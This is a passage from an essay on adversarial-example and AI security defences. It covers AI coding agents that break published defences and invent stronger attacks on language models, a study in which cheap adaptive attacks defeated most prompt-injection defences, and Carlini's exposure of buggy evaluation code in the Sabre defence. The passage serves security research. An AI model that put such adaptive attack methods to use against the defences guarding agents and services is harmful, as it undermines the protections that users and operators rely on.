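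Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts cost $0.51 per defence and broke 13% of the real defences, or about $4 per success. Some of the defences had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results, so memorised attacks probably explain little of the models' success.

The agents had the source code, so the test does not show whether an agent can extract a key from a hosted service. But an attacker who searches by queries may not need to design anything new, since they can run existing HopSkipJump software with little other skill, even against a shuffled model. Automation matters more for attacks like the one on AI-Guardian, which someone had to invent for that defence.

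Newer agents would probably do better than Claude Opus 4. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining parts of them. Against one model trained to resist attack, the best new method succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. The agents could compute the models' gradients, so this result too is weak evidence about extracting secrets. But it shows that an agent can now improve an attack algorithm, whereas in 2023 GPT-4 only wrote code for Carlini's algorithm.

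Two other studies concern attackers with fewer resources. *Robot Visions* (2026) describes a program, written with an AI coding assistant, that solves reCAPTCHA, Google's test for keeping out automated visitors. A second solver needed only a written prompt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Five of the defences stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but a cheap automated attack that adapted to each defence got past all of those five except Progent. Automation is therefore weakening defences that rely on attackers lacking the skill or patience to adapt.

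### The cost of false assurance

A defence that doesn't work can do more harm than no defence if people rely on it. Sabre, presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters noise out of an input before classifying it. Diallo and Patras, who designed it, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a bound of 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of their evaluation code, and the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. A company that trusted the published figure would have expected about 11% of attacks to succeed, when a correct attack would have succeeded every time.

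Sabre's failure was due to a coding error, not a leaked secret. The evaluation code substituted the identity function in the backward pass, although Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient. Carlini removed this substitution, which had weakened the attack.

Diallo and Patras accepted that this broke the defence, and added a step that rounds pixel values. They had tried to give this step a usable gradient, but its output jumped up at each rounding threshold and sloped slightly down in between. The gradient was therefore negative almost everywhere, even though the output rose overall, and an attacker who followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini changed another line of code and again succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, this time using a model he had trained himself with their code. In his blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024),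 he reports that a third version also failed after he disabled one line.

The reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size can turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier must give that square a single label, so with ten classes it can be right only about 10% of the time. In another test, on speech recordings, the model's accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 guide to testing defences and images of the results, and it identified both anomalies when he pointed it to the relevant parts.

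Diallo and Patras objected to using a language model to judge research. They also replied that the attacks improved accuracy because Sabre filters more strongly when it detects more noise, and that a harmful change may exist without any given attack finding it. That last point is true of attacks in general, but an attacker doesn't need to search for a grey square. They had left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work, so their figures could not show how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

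Testers can easily make the same mistake with secret transformations, because if they expect the key to stop an attack, they have little reason to question a low success rate. AprilPyone and Kiya's first SPSA tests were also falsely reassuring. A company that hides its method as well as its key has to find such errors itself, whereas publishing the method lets outsiders look for them, as Carlini did with Sabre's code.
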